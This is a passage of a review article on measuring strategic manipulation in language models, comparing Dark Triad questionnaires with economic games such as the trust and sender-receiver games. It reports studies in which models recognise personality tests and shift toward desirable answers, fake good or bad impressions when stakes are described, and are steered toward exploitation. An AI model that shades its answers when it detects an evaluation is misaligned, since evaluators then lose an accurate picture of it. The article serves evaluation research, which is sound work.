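# Questionnaires and economic games as measures of strategic manipulation in language models

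## Questionnaires, games and what each records

Strategic manipulation means deliberately exploiting or deceiving another party for one's own gain. People who evaluate large language models want to know how readily a model does this before they let it negotiate, advise customers or handle money. They can give the model a personality questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people, or they can describe a situation in which the model would gain by exploiting or deceiving someone and see what it chooses. For decades, economists have studied people using such situations, in the form of small games with fixed rules and payoffs.

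A questionnaire records self-reports about the respondent's traits, attitudes or intentions. An economic game records a choice that gives one player more and another less. The difference is easy to see with people, who can earn money by keeping a partner's share but not by ticking a box. A language model receives both tasks as text and may answer either with a single digit, and it is an open question whether payoffs written into a prompt motivate the model at all.

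Manipulation takes two forms, exploitation and deception. Exploitation is gaining at the expense of someone who has trusted, contributed or cannot resist. It need not involve a lie. Someone who borrows money on a handshake and keeps it may never have said anything false. Deception is sending a message that the sender has reason to think is false, in order to gain when the other party believes it. In a model, one can increase without the other. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, amplified internal features linked to dark personality traits in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and had it rate its choices in short everyday scenarios. Its ratings rose in the exploitation scenarios and did not change in the deception scenarios. The two forms can be hard to distinguish. Berg and Lulla classed letting a useful misunderstanding stand as exploitation and hiding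 a car's defect from a buyer as deception, though a person can do either by keeping quiet. Under the definitions used here, a seller who stays silent exploits the buyer's ignorance, and deceives the buyer only by saying that the car is sound.

Willingness to manipulate is also different from ability. A model that sends an honest message in a game may be unwilling to lie, or may not have worked out that lying would earn it more, and its score is the same either way. To measure willingness, an evaluator has to check separately that the model understands the game, for instance by asking it what each player earns under each choice. Questionnaires, by contrast, don't test ability, because a model can agree that manipulation is useful without being good at it.

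### MACH-IV and the SD3

The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis published MACH-IV in 1970 to measure Machiavellianism, a trait marked by cynicism, calculated manipulation and the belief that ends justify means. Its 20 statements cover morals, human nature and tactics. In *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items* (2019), Miller, Nicols and Konopaske had students answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreeing that it is hard to get ahead without cutting corners raises the score, as does agreeing that it is wise to flatter important people.

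Other items are scored in reverse. Agreeing that most people are brave, or that one should give one's real reasons when asking for a favour, counts against Machiavellianism, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 8 and a 7 becomes a 1. *Machiavellianism and Adult Attachment in General Interpersonal Relationships and Close Relationships* describes ten items scored in each direction, with a constant 20 added to the sum of the 20 answers. Totals therefore range from 40 to 160, with a midpoint of 100. Balancing the items prevents a respondent who agrees with everything from getting a high score. After reversal, twenty answers of 7 become ten 7s and ten 1s, which sum to 80 and give a total of 100. Raw totals are not comparable across studies because some researchers use a different answer scale. *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, for example, had people answer from 1 to 5.

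The total score combines answers that are only loosely related. Miller and colleagues found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68 in their first sample of 295 students. Alpha approaches 1 as the answers to different items move together, and 0.68 is low for a 20-item scale. Their analysis split the items into six clusters, and earlier analyses had found between three and nine. Two people can therefore get the same total when one thinks that people are lazy and cowardly and the other recommends flattery and false reasons, though only the second has endorsed anything like manipulation.

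Some of the wording in MACH-IV is also dated. One item depends on knowing who P. T. Barnum was and what he supposedly thought about suckers. Miller and colleagues replaced it with a plain statement about how easily most people fall for tricks, and rewrote seven other items. *Behind the Screen* (2024), an early study of ChatGPT, used similarly modernized wording to give the model the questionnaire 100 times.

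The Short Dark Triad (SD3), which Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published in 2014, covers the three traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism, narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). It has 27 items, nine for each trait, with answers from 1 to 5. On five items, a higher answer indicates less of the trait, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. Each trait score is the average of its nine answers, and Berg and Lulla average the three trait scores to get a total.

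Only one of the nine items on the SD3's Machiavellianism scale, as printed in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), concerns the respondent's own conduct. It is a first-person statement about liking to get one's way through clever manipulation. The other eight are maxims and beliefs, for example that telling one's secrets is unwise, that it is useful to remember things one could later use against people, or that most people can be manipulated. A respondent can therefore firmly reject the first-person item and still score well above the average person. Strongly disagreeing with that item (1) and agreeing with the other eight (4 each) gives an average of 33/9, or 3.67. The human average is about 3.20, according to figures for 998 people that Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, pooled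 from the original SD3 research. None of the nine items is reverse-scored, so nothing offsets the increase in score from a habit of agreeing.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

Berg and Lulla's prompt told the model that it was taking a personality questionnaire and had to answer each statement with one digit from 1 to 5. Their software looked for a digit in the reply, retried up to four times if it found none, and marked the item as missing if the retries also failed. Kratzke and colleagues, who gave the SD3 to 12 models in March and April 2026, offered five verbal answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement and converted them to numbers afterwards.

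Both procedures require an answer, and both lose information when the model does not give one. Kratzke and colleagues discarded every reply outside the format, including refusals. This removed few replies for most models, but Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, produced only 14,180 usable answers out of an expected 45,900 in the main condition, mostly because of formatting trouble. Refusing to rate a statement about getting back at people is arguably evidence of how a model behaves, but a score computed from the remaining items leaves it out.

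A model can also answer the same item differently each time, because it draws each word at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. Researchers therefore repeat the questionnaire and average the answers. Berg and Lulla ran it five times at a temperature of 0.5. Kratzke and colleagues collected 100 answers per item at 1.0, and found that the most common answer made up 57 to 93 percent of the total on average, depending on the model. These 100 answers are closer to one respondent answering 100 times than to 100 respondents answering once, so Kratzke and colleagues average them before making any comparison.

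Temperature can change a model's average score as well as the spread of its answers, so a report of a questionnaire score is incomplete without the temperature. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* tested older OpenAI models on a short Spanish version of a different personality test, 100 times at each setting. GPT-4o's average extraversion score, out of a possible 6, was 0.26 at a temperature of 0 and 3.41 at 0.5.

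The prompt also determines who the model answers as. Researchers use persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a character with given traits, to see how far a score will move. Kratzke and colleagues used one even for their neutral baseline, telling the models to answer as a "human". The baseline scores may therefore reflect what a model expects of a typical person as much as anything about the model. Berg and Lulla's baseline had no persona, so the two sets of scores do not measure quite the same thing, even though the items are identical.

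### The games and the choices that count

Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) present these games in *Economic Games* as tools for studying prosocial behaviour. Researchers interested in manipulation use the same games to study the choices that prosocial players avoid. Not every selfish choice is manipulative, and the four games differ a lot in how clearly they separate manipulative choices from other selfish ones.

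In the **trust game**, one player, the investor, has 10 units of money and may send any part of it to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. If the investor sends all 10, the trustee receives 30 and decides how much to return. Returning 15 splits the money equally. If the trustee returns less than 10, the investor has lost money by trusting, and a trustee who returns nothing keeps all 30.

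A trustee who keeps the whole 30 plainly exploits the investor's trust, without lying. Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2016), in *Take the Money and Run*, consider the trustee's decision an ideal setting for exploitative behaviour, because the investor is completely exposed and the trustee faces no consequences. That holds only if the game ends there. Over repeated rounds, an investor can stop sending money, so a trustee who returns half may just be protecting future income. The investor's choice provides little evidence about manipulation, because an investor who sends nothing may simply be careful. If both players care only about their own money, the trustee will keep everything, and the investor will foresee this and send nothing. In practice, people usually send and return some money.

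**Public goods game.** Four players start with 10 units each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 on it regardless of what the others do. The payoffs when each player contributes either everything or nothing are as follows.

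| Players who contribute 10 | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A single free rider among three contributors ends with 22 instead of 16 and leaves each of the others with 4 less. This is exploitation if the free rider expected the others to contribute. If the player expected everyone to keep their money, holding back looks more like self-defence, since a lone contributor ends with 4. A total contribution of zero is consistent with either motive. Telling the player beforehand that the other three have already put in their 10 rules out self-defence as an explanation.

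**Ultimatum game.** A proposer suggests how to split 10 with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but real responders may reject an offer they find insulting, and the proposer knows this.

This makes a generous offer hard to interpret, because it may reflect the proposer's belief about the responder rather than a concern for fairness. Suppose a proposer thinks that an offer of 5 out of 10 is certain to be accepted and that an offer of 2 has an even chance. Offering 5 earns 5, while offering 2 earns 8 half the time, or 4 on average, so even a proposer with no interest in fairness would offer the even split. If the proposer instead thought the low offer had a 90 percent chance of being accepted, it would earn 7.2 on average, and the same selfish proposer would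 offer 2.

In the dictator game, one player divides the 10 and the other cannot reject the split. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, treat the amount given as a measure of how far the dictator departs from self-interest. A player who offers 5 in the ultimatum game and also gives 5 as dictator probably cares about fairness or about the other person. One who offers 5 in the ultimatum game but gives nothing as dictator was mostly trying to avoid rejection. Comparing the two amounts shows strategic calculation that could not be detected from either amount alone.

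Neither the ultimatum game nor the dictator game is a strong test of manipulation. A low ultimatum offer is greedy, but the responder sees it and can refuse. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot resist a dictator who keeps everything. This fits part of the definition of exploitation, but the recipient has not trusted anyone or contributed anything.

The **sender-receiver game** is the only one of the four that requires a message, so it is the only one that tests deception directly. The economist Uri Gneezy published the standard design in 2005. The sender sees the payoffs of two options. For example, option A might pay the sender 5 and the receiver 6, while option B pays the sender 6 and the receiver 5. The receiver doesn't see the payoffs and chooses after reading one of two messages from the sender, either that A pays the receiver more or that B does. The message about B is false,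 and if the receiver follows it, the sender gets 1 more than under A and the receiver gets 1 less.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave people and models a six-trial version of the sender-receiver game. In three trials, a false message raised the sender's payoff and lowered the receiver's. In the other three, telling the truth helped the receiver at little or no cost to the sender. Using both kinds of trial helps distinguish a player who lies only when it raises their payoff from one who sends false messages indiscriminately.

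A true message is not always honest, because a sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of any advice can tell the truth in order to mislead. Experimenters therefore sometimes ask senders what they think the receiver will do. A model's message may also not depend on the payoffs. Berg and Lulla tested this with the version of the game that they gave to Llama. When they swapped the wording of the two messages, the model's numeric answer changed, which showed that it was reading the messages and not just picking a position. When they swapped the payoffs of the two options, it still recommended option B. When allowed to explain itself, it described an option as better for itself in cases where both options paid the sender the same. Recommending B regardless of the payoffs is not evidence of honesty, because the model may not have understood what a lie would earn. This greatly weakens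 the finding that its deception did not change, at least for this game.

A model receives each of these games as a written description, and the same game can be described in many ways. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, separate the features that affect payoffs from everything else in the prompt. In an ultimatum game, the stake, the permitted offers and the results of acceptance and rejection affect payoffs, but whether the proposer is called "Participant 365", "Employee 47" or "Player A" does not. Descriptions that differ only in such details are payoff-equivalent wordings. A model that offers 5 under one label and 2 under another has not shown a settled attitude to fairness, and an evaluator who tried only one wording would miss the inconsistency.

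### Correlation and effect size

Questionnaire scores can be compared with game scores using a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two scores rise and fall together across a group. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. In *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language*, for example, people's SD3 scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at 0.52. Squaring that gives 0.27, so one score accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in the other.

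Predictive validity is how well a score on one measure predicts behaviour observed separately, and researchers often express it as a correlation. They might correlate people's MACH-IV totals with the amounts those people return as trustees. Testing one model under one prompt gives only one pair of scores, however often the model answers, so calculating such a correlation for models requires many models, or many versions of one.

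A standardized effect size divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Cohen's *d* and Hedges' *g* are two closely related versions. On the SD3's Machiavellianism scale, the human standard deviation is 0.585, so a model averaging 2.6 would be about one standard deviation below the human average of 3.2. Kratzke and colleagues call an effect size of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large, and 1.3 or above extreme.

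Those labels depend on which standard deviation the difference is divided by. Berg and Lulla's intervention raised Llama's SD3 total from 2.56 to 3.31, and they report a *d* of 10.09. The *d* is so large because they divided by the variation among five runs of the same model, which scored nearly the same each time. Scores vary far more between people, with standard deviations of 0.53 to 0.62 on the three SD3 traits. Dividing the same 0.75-point rise by those standard deviations would give a *d* of roughly 1.2 to 1.4.

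## The case for questionnaires

Supporters of questionnaires argue that a single game covers little behavior. A sender-receiver game records whether a player misled one stranger over one sum of money. MACH-IV and the SD3 cover flattery, secrets, revenge, cutting corners and the respondent's opinion of other people, and a person can answer them from years of experience that a laboratory could not reproduce. Psychologists also have decades of data on how people with high and low scores differ. Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 the SD3 and several other tests partly because such measures have long been useful for making predictions about people.

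The questionnaires' track record comes from people, however. A person who agrees that it is wise to flatter important people is partly reporting their own past behavior. A language model may have no comparable memory of its conduct, so the same answer could mean something different. Supporters of questionnaires therefore have to show separately that the scales work on models.

Questionnaires are also easier to run than economic games, although this matters less for models than for people. An experimenter who runs a trust game with people has to recruit pairs of players and pay them. For a model, a game and a questionnaire are both short texts that software can repeat thousands of times. A ready-made questionnaire still saves some design work, since it needs no payoffs or comprehension checks.

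A questionnaire has many items with fixed wording, so researchers can check whether the answers are consistent with each other and stay the same over time. They can't do this with a game played once. Speed gave GPT-3.5 the same tests on four dates in June and July 2023 and found that its answers varied more than a person's should over six weeks. This was evidence against the idea that GPT-3.5 had a stable personality, but it also showed that repeated questionnaires can detect such instability.

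### Reliability and validity in models

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025. Their main instrument was the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item questionnaire that measures the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They also used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

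Calculating a correlation requires many respondents, so the researchers simulated 1,250 with each model. They did this by combining 50 short biographical descriptions (one is of an aquarium blogger with a peanut allergy) with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. With 419 items, this produced 523,750 answers per model. They presented each item separately and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

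Reliability depended heavily on training. Flan-PaLM 62B, a version of Google's PaLM trained to follow instructions, had alphas in the mid to high 0.90s. PaLM 62B, which lacked that training, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67.

The researchers then checked whether the two Big Five questionnaires agreed, which psychologists call convergent validity. For GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. For the Llama 2 models without instruction training, the correlation was about 0. A good test should also agree less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity), and the researchers wanted same-trait correlations to exceed different-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with a gap of 0.48. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap was only 0.28, even though its same-trait correlation was 0.84, because its scores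 on different traits were too strongly correlated.

Finally, Serapio-García and colleagues looked at criterion validity, meaning whether scores relate to outside measures as they do in people. Agreeable people are less aggressive, for example, and the larger models' scores showed the same pattern. But the outside measures were the 11 other tests, which are also questionnaires. A model that has learned from human writing which statements tend to go together could pass all of these checks without behaving accordingly. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that whatever makes a model good at understanding language also helps it imitate human traits. They did go beyond questionnaires in one way, showing that prompts describing a personality also changed the social media posts a model wrote.

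In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, the first author presents the method as a way to test how well an AI evaluation "can predict behaviour in the real world". The games in later sections are one place to try the method for that purpose. The published checks concern differences among 1,250 characters played by one model, so they don't establish whether the questionnaire can detect differences between models, as an evaluator choosing between two models would need.

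### What models score on the Dark Triad

The largest set of Dark Triad scores comes from Kratzke and colleagues, who collected more than 540,000 SD3 answers from 12 widely accessible models, not just the most capable ones. When the prompt told the models to answer as a "human", they averaged 2.81 on Machiavellianism (about 0.67 human standard deviations below people), 3.13 on narcissism (about 0.57 above) and 2.26 on psychopathy (about 0.16 above). Having the models reason before answering lowered all three averages slightly.

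The models also answered as 16 other characters of various ages, genders and religions. Their averages over all 17 personas were as follows.

| Model | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 1.80 | 2.93 | 1.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.06 | 3.06 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3 VL-8B | 2.15 | 3.00 | 2.07 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.36 | 3.01 | 1.89 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 2.41 | 2.69 | 1.63 |
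| Gemini-2.5 Flash | 2.46 | 2.92 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3 VL-32B | 2.56 | 3.03 | 1.62 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 2.57 | 3.32 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.58 | 2.99 | 2.14 |
| Ministral3 Mini | 2.76 | 2.83 | 2.47 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2.77 | 2.91 | 1.66 |
| EuroLLM 22b | 2.80 | 3.35 | 2.80 |
| *Human average* | *3.20* | *2.83* | *2.16* |

All 12 models score below the human average on Machiavellianism, the trait closest to strategic manipulation, but the persona affects the score about as much as the choice of model does. Telling the models to answer as a Sikh lowered their average Machiavellianism from 2.81 to 1.70, slightly more than the full gap between Grok and EuroLLM. The other religious personas also lowered it, while changing the character's gender had almost no effect. Kratzke and colleagues think that religious descriptions call up moral norms from the training data. They treat the scores as describing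 how a model responds to this questionnaire under a given prompt, not as a measure of its personality.

An average can also mislead about a single model. Mistral Medium averaged 2.77, near the middle of the five-point scale, but most of its answers must have been close to one end or the other. Their standard deviation across items and personas was 1.73, and the highest possible on that scale is about 2.

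### The noise argument

A questionnaire may correlate only weakly with a game because the game score is too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. A weak correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that the questionnaire is a poor measure.

Suppose that each score is the sum of a true value and random noise, and that the noise is unrelated to anything else. The reliability of a score is then the share of its variance that comes from true values. Noise spreads the scores out without adding to what the two measures have in common, so it shrinks the correlation by a predictable amount:

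observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the game)

Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80, a one-shot game has a reliability of 0.30, and the true correlation between the traits they measure is 0.50. The observed correlation would be about 0.25, because measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.80 × 0.30, which is 0.49. A perfect true correlation would therefore appear as 0.49.

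The questionnaire's advantage in this example can come entirely from its length. If any two items correlate at 0.30, the average of *k* items has a reliability of 0.30*k* / (1 + 0.30(*k* − 1)). An SD3 scale has nine items, which gives a reliability of 2.7/3.4, or 0.79. A one-shot game is in effect a one-item scale. Averaging ten comparable games would give a reliability of 0.81 and raise the observed correlation from about 0.25 to 0.40. The argument therefore supports measuring more than once, which a questionnaire does by design.

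Correcting for unreliability also can't turn a near-zero correlation into a large one. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.05 implies a true one of about 0.10. The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. If someone ticks the same box for every item, alpha can be high for reasons unrelated to the trait.

With models, an evaluator can remove much of the noise by repeating the game. Suppose a model sends the false message 60 percent of the time. A single run shows either a lie or the truth, but the rate of lying over 1,000 independent runs will usually be within about 3 percentage points of 60 percent. Chance variation between runs is then unlikely to explain a weak correlation.

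Repeating a prompt doesn't remove the effect of its wording, though. If a model lies 80 percent of the time when the prompt calls the players employees and 20 percent of the time when it calls them participants, running the first version 1,000 times only gives a precise estimate of 80 percent. The evaluator has to average over many wordings that keep the same payoffs, much as a questionnaire averages over items. The noise argument still applies to any test that uses a single prompt, however many times it is run.

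Games may be more vulnerable than questionnaires to some kinds of error. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks, such as choices between lotteries, to measure personality and risk-taking. Many models preferred a particular label or position whatever the option contained, and random sampling doesn't explain this because the temperature was 0. On tasks where the risky option appeared in each position about equally often, the models' choices showed almost no consistent attitude to risk, and on one task alpha was −0.52. These tasks measured risk-taking, not exploitation or deception, but Llama's tendency to recommend option B in the sender-receiver game is the same kind of problem.

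### Answers that look good

The main objection to questionnaires is that respondents can see which answers look good. Psychologists call this distortion social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found this bias in the models of that time by varying how many questions a model saw at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of 1 to 20 questions and started a new session for each batch.

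As the batches grew, GPT-4's answers moved toward the desirable end of all five traits. Its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 out of 5, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. Several questions together probably reveal that the task is a personality test. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could each tell that they came from a personality test more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect on its answers as showing it five questions.

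A reliability check would not have detected this shift toward desirable answers. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 on every trait, because answers that all shift in the desirable direction remain consistent with one another. A tendency to agree with items does not fully explain the shift, since reversing every item only reduced it from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations in GPT-4.

The bias differs between models, so a model that recognizes the test more easily could look better than the others. When Salecha and colleagues compared batches of one and ten questions, the shift in scores ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. Asking one question per prompt, as Kratzke and colleagues did, avoids the cue of seeing several questions together. It probably helps less with the Dark Triad, where a single statement about clever manipulation makes the purpose fairly obvious.

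### Scenarios instead of self-descriptions

Some supporters have responded by changing the items. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test that describes a situation and asks what to do. The researchers began with the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and the 27 of the SD3. They used GPT-4 to expand these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, then matched each one with five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge. This produced 8,000 multiple-choice questions, about 1,000 for each of eight traits.

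One question, adapted from a statement about being outgoing, describes someone who walks to clear their head, says that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Every question has four options, two that suit a person high in the trait being measured and two that suit a person low in it. Two psychology professionals sorted the options for 200 questions into high and low with 97.5 percent accuracy.

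TRAIT reduced two practical problems, refusals and sensitivity to the order of the options. When eight models could answer freely, they refused 45.7 percent of SD3 items but only 3.3 percent of TRAIT's Dark Triad questions. Changing the order of the options changed 66.5 percent of their SD3 answers and 28.2 percent of their TRAIT answers, which is still a lot. The models were GPT-3.5 and seven small open models that are now old.

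A model's TRAIT score is, roughly, the percentage of questions on which it favours a high-trait option. On the Dark Triad, models with alignment training, which teaches them to be helpful and safe, averaged 9.3, compared with 27.0 for models without it. Lee and colleagues followed one model through two stages of this training. Its Machiavellianism score fell by 35.4 points when it learned to imitate example answers, then changed by only 0.6 when it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The scores therefore respond to training, but they would also fall if training had only taught the model which option looks best.

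### Faking good and faking bad

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested whether scenario-based scores stay stable when a model has something to gain from making a particular impression. They gave TRAIT's Dark Triad questions to DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5, at a temperature of 0. In the baseline prompt, they told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. With this prompt, Machiavellianism had the highest median score, narcissism had a lower one, and most psychopathy scores were close to zero.

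Four other prompts described a job application or a court assessment in which a good or bad impression might help. None included instructions on how to answer.

| Setting | What was at stake | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job, good impression | A post at a psychological treatment centre | Fell in most models | Fell in all seven |
| Court, good impression | Lighter custody and a return to society | Smaller falls, a few slight rises | Mostly small falls, but rose in DeepSeek and Gemma |
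| Job, bad impression | A leadership post with decisions that hurt employees | Rose in most models | Varied, often with little change or a fall |
| Court, bad impression | Treatment instead of punishment for someone judged impaired | Mixed | Varied, often with little change or a fall |

Most models' psychopathy scores could fall only slightly because they started near zero. Mistral Large 3 started relatively high, and its score dropped substantially in both good-impression settings. The rises in the leadership setting are harder to interpret, because a manager who has to cut jobs may need to make harsh choices. A model that gives harsher answers could therefore be describing the role accurately rather than faking.

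The increases in the bad-impression settings were less consistent than the decreases in the good-impression ones. To test whether the models could score higher, Popa and colleagues wrote two more prompts with explicit instructions. The job prompt told the model to project a ruthless strategic profile, and the court prompt told it to simulate severe psychological deficits. Under the job prompt, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points, and psychopathy scores rose sharply in several models. The court prompt produced smaller but substantial increases.

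These large shifts mostly show that the models follow instructions, but they also show that a model with a low baseline score can still produce manipulative answers. Some models held back by not answering. GPT-4.1's replies were missing or blocked on 37.4 to 61.1 percent of questions, mainly under the explicit court prompt, but the answers it gave showed some of the largest increases.

The finding that scores changed even without instructions is more damaging to the case for questionnaires. Rewriting self-descriptions as scenarios does not hide what a question measures. If two psychologists can tell the high-trait options from the low-trait ones almost every time, a capable model presumably can too. An evaluator can still learn something by asking the same questions under several framings and reporting the range of scores.

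### Contradictory answers

Reverse-scored items expose another problem, a respondent's general lean toward one end of the answer scale. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" will usually disagree with "I keep my cool", and Meyer and colleagues used such pairs to separate the trait from this lean. They averaged each respondent's raw answers to the regular items and to the reverse-scored items separately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the trait estimate is half the difference between the two averages (regular minus reverse-scored) plus 3, the midpoint. The lean estimate is the mean of the two averages minus 3.

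Someone who averages 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm items gets a trait score of 4 and a lean of 0. A model that averages 4 on both gets a trait score of 3 and a lean of 1. It agreed equally with both kinds of item, so its answers don't show how much it worries. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item on the IPIP-NEO.

Across nearly 21,000 people, the averages for the two kinds of item correlated between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait, but across the 56 models they correlated between +0.61 and +0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the lean accounts for 81 to 90 percent of this variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Some models leaned high and others low, so sycophancy or a general eagerness to agree does not explain it. Again, a high alpha does not show that a scale is free of the lean, since alpha was between 0.85 and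 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items and fell to around zero on balanced ones.

The Machiavellianism scale of the Short Dark Triad (SD3) has no reversed items, so a low score could come from a model that rejects cynicism or from one that tends to choose low numbers. MACH-IV has equal numbers of regular and reversed items, so an evaluator can check for this tendency by comparing the two halves.

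Serapio-García and colleagues found high reliability on the same IPIP-NEO, which has nearly equal numbers of positively and negatively worded items. Both findings can be right. The differences among 1,250 characters played by one model seem to have followed what the items said, while most of the difference among 56 models answering without a character came from their lean toward one end of the answer scale, regardless of the item. A questionnaire may therefore be better at detecting the effect of a persona prompt than at ranking models.

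Supporters can reply that the lean is weaker in more capable models. In Meyer and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 0.48 for the open models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The average person scored 0.09 on the same measure. Supporters can also point to stable differences between models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated questionnaires pick up information specific to each model, and concludes that the profiles depend partly on the prompt but are not arbitrary products of it. Models were harder to identify from their answers across languages than within one. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's lean is stable too, so a recognizable profile could still reflect answering habits.

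Kratzke and colleagues make a more modest case, which these objections weaken less. They propose using the SD3 to screen models and to track how answers change between versions, with repeated sampling and varied prompts. A sudden rise in agreement with statements about manipulation would be worth investigating even if nobody knew what trait, if any, it reflected. To use the score to predict behavior, an evaluator would need to observe that behavior separately. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, acknowledges that such a check would strengthen its interpretation and leaves it to future work.

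## The case for games with payoffs

A player can describe itself as honest without giving anything up, but in a game it may have to accept a lower payoff to tell the truth. Researchers who favor games think this makes the choice better evidence than the description. They can also vary the difference in payoff and see at what point the player starts to lie.

In the sender-receiver game, for example, an experimenter can keep the receiver's loss from a false message at 1 while offering the sender a gain of 1, 2, 5 or 10. Suppose Ana tells the truth when a lie would earn her 1 or 2 and lies when it would earn her 5 or 10, while Ben lies every time. On a questionnaire, both might strongly agree that honesty is the best policy, but the game shows that Ana will give up 2 to avoid lying and Ben won't give up 1. The experimenter can then keep the gain fixed and raise the receiver's loss to test whether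 either of them cares how much harm the lie does.

The amount of money at stake can affect whether people cooperate. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same person faced several stakes, cooperation was more common at the lower ones, whatever the absolute amounts. An experimenter who tried only one stake could have classed the same person as cooperative or selfish, depending on the stake.

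### Revealed preference and induced value

The argument for games rests on revealed preference, the idea that choices show what someone wants. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, explain that one can infer an agent's utility function from its choices if the choices are consistent enough. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such function. Starting with C, they would pay a little to swap it for B, again to swap B for A, and again to get C back, ending up where they started with less money.

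Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, checked 12 models for inconsistencies like this, using menus of investments with a stated return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse on both measures. But moving an option to another position or adding a plainly inferior third option could change how much a model valued it. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. This is a problem for measuring the payoff at which a sender starts to lie, because at that point the sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

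To know what a player gave up by making a choice, an experimenter also has to know what the options were worth to the player. In *Experimental economics* (1976), the economist Vernon Smith proposed using money to induce that value. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) shows how this works in a laboratory market. The experimenter invents a good with no use and promises to buy it back from each buyer at set prices, say $3.00 for the first unit and $2.50 for the second. If the market price is $2.75, the buyer gains 25 cents on the first unit and would lose 25 cents on the second, so the buyer should stop at one. Because the experimenter sets the buyback prices, they know what each unit is worth to the buyer without having to ask.

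Induced value depends on three conditions:

- **Nonsatiation:** players prefer more of the reward to less when nothing else differs.
- **Saliency:** the reward depends on what players do. A fixed fee for turning up fails this condition.
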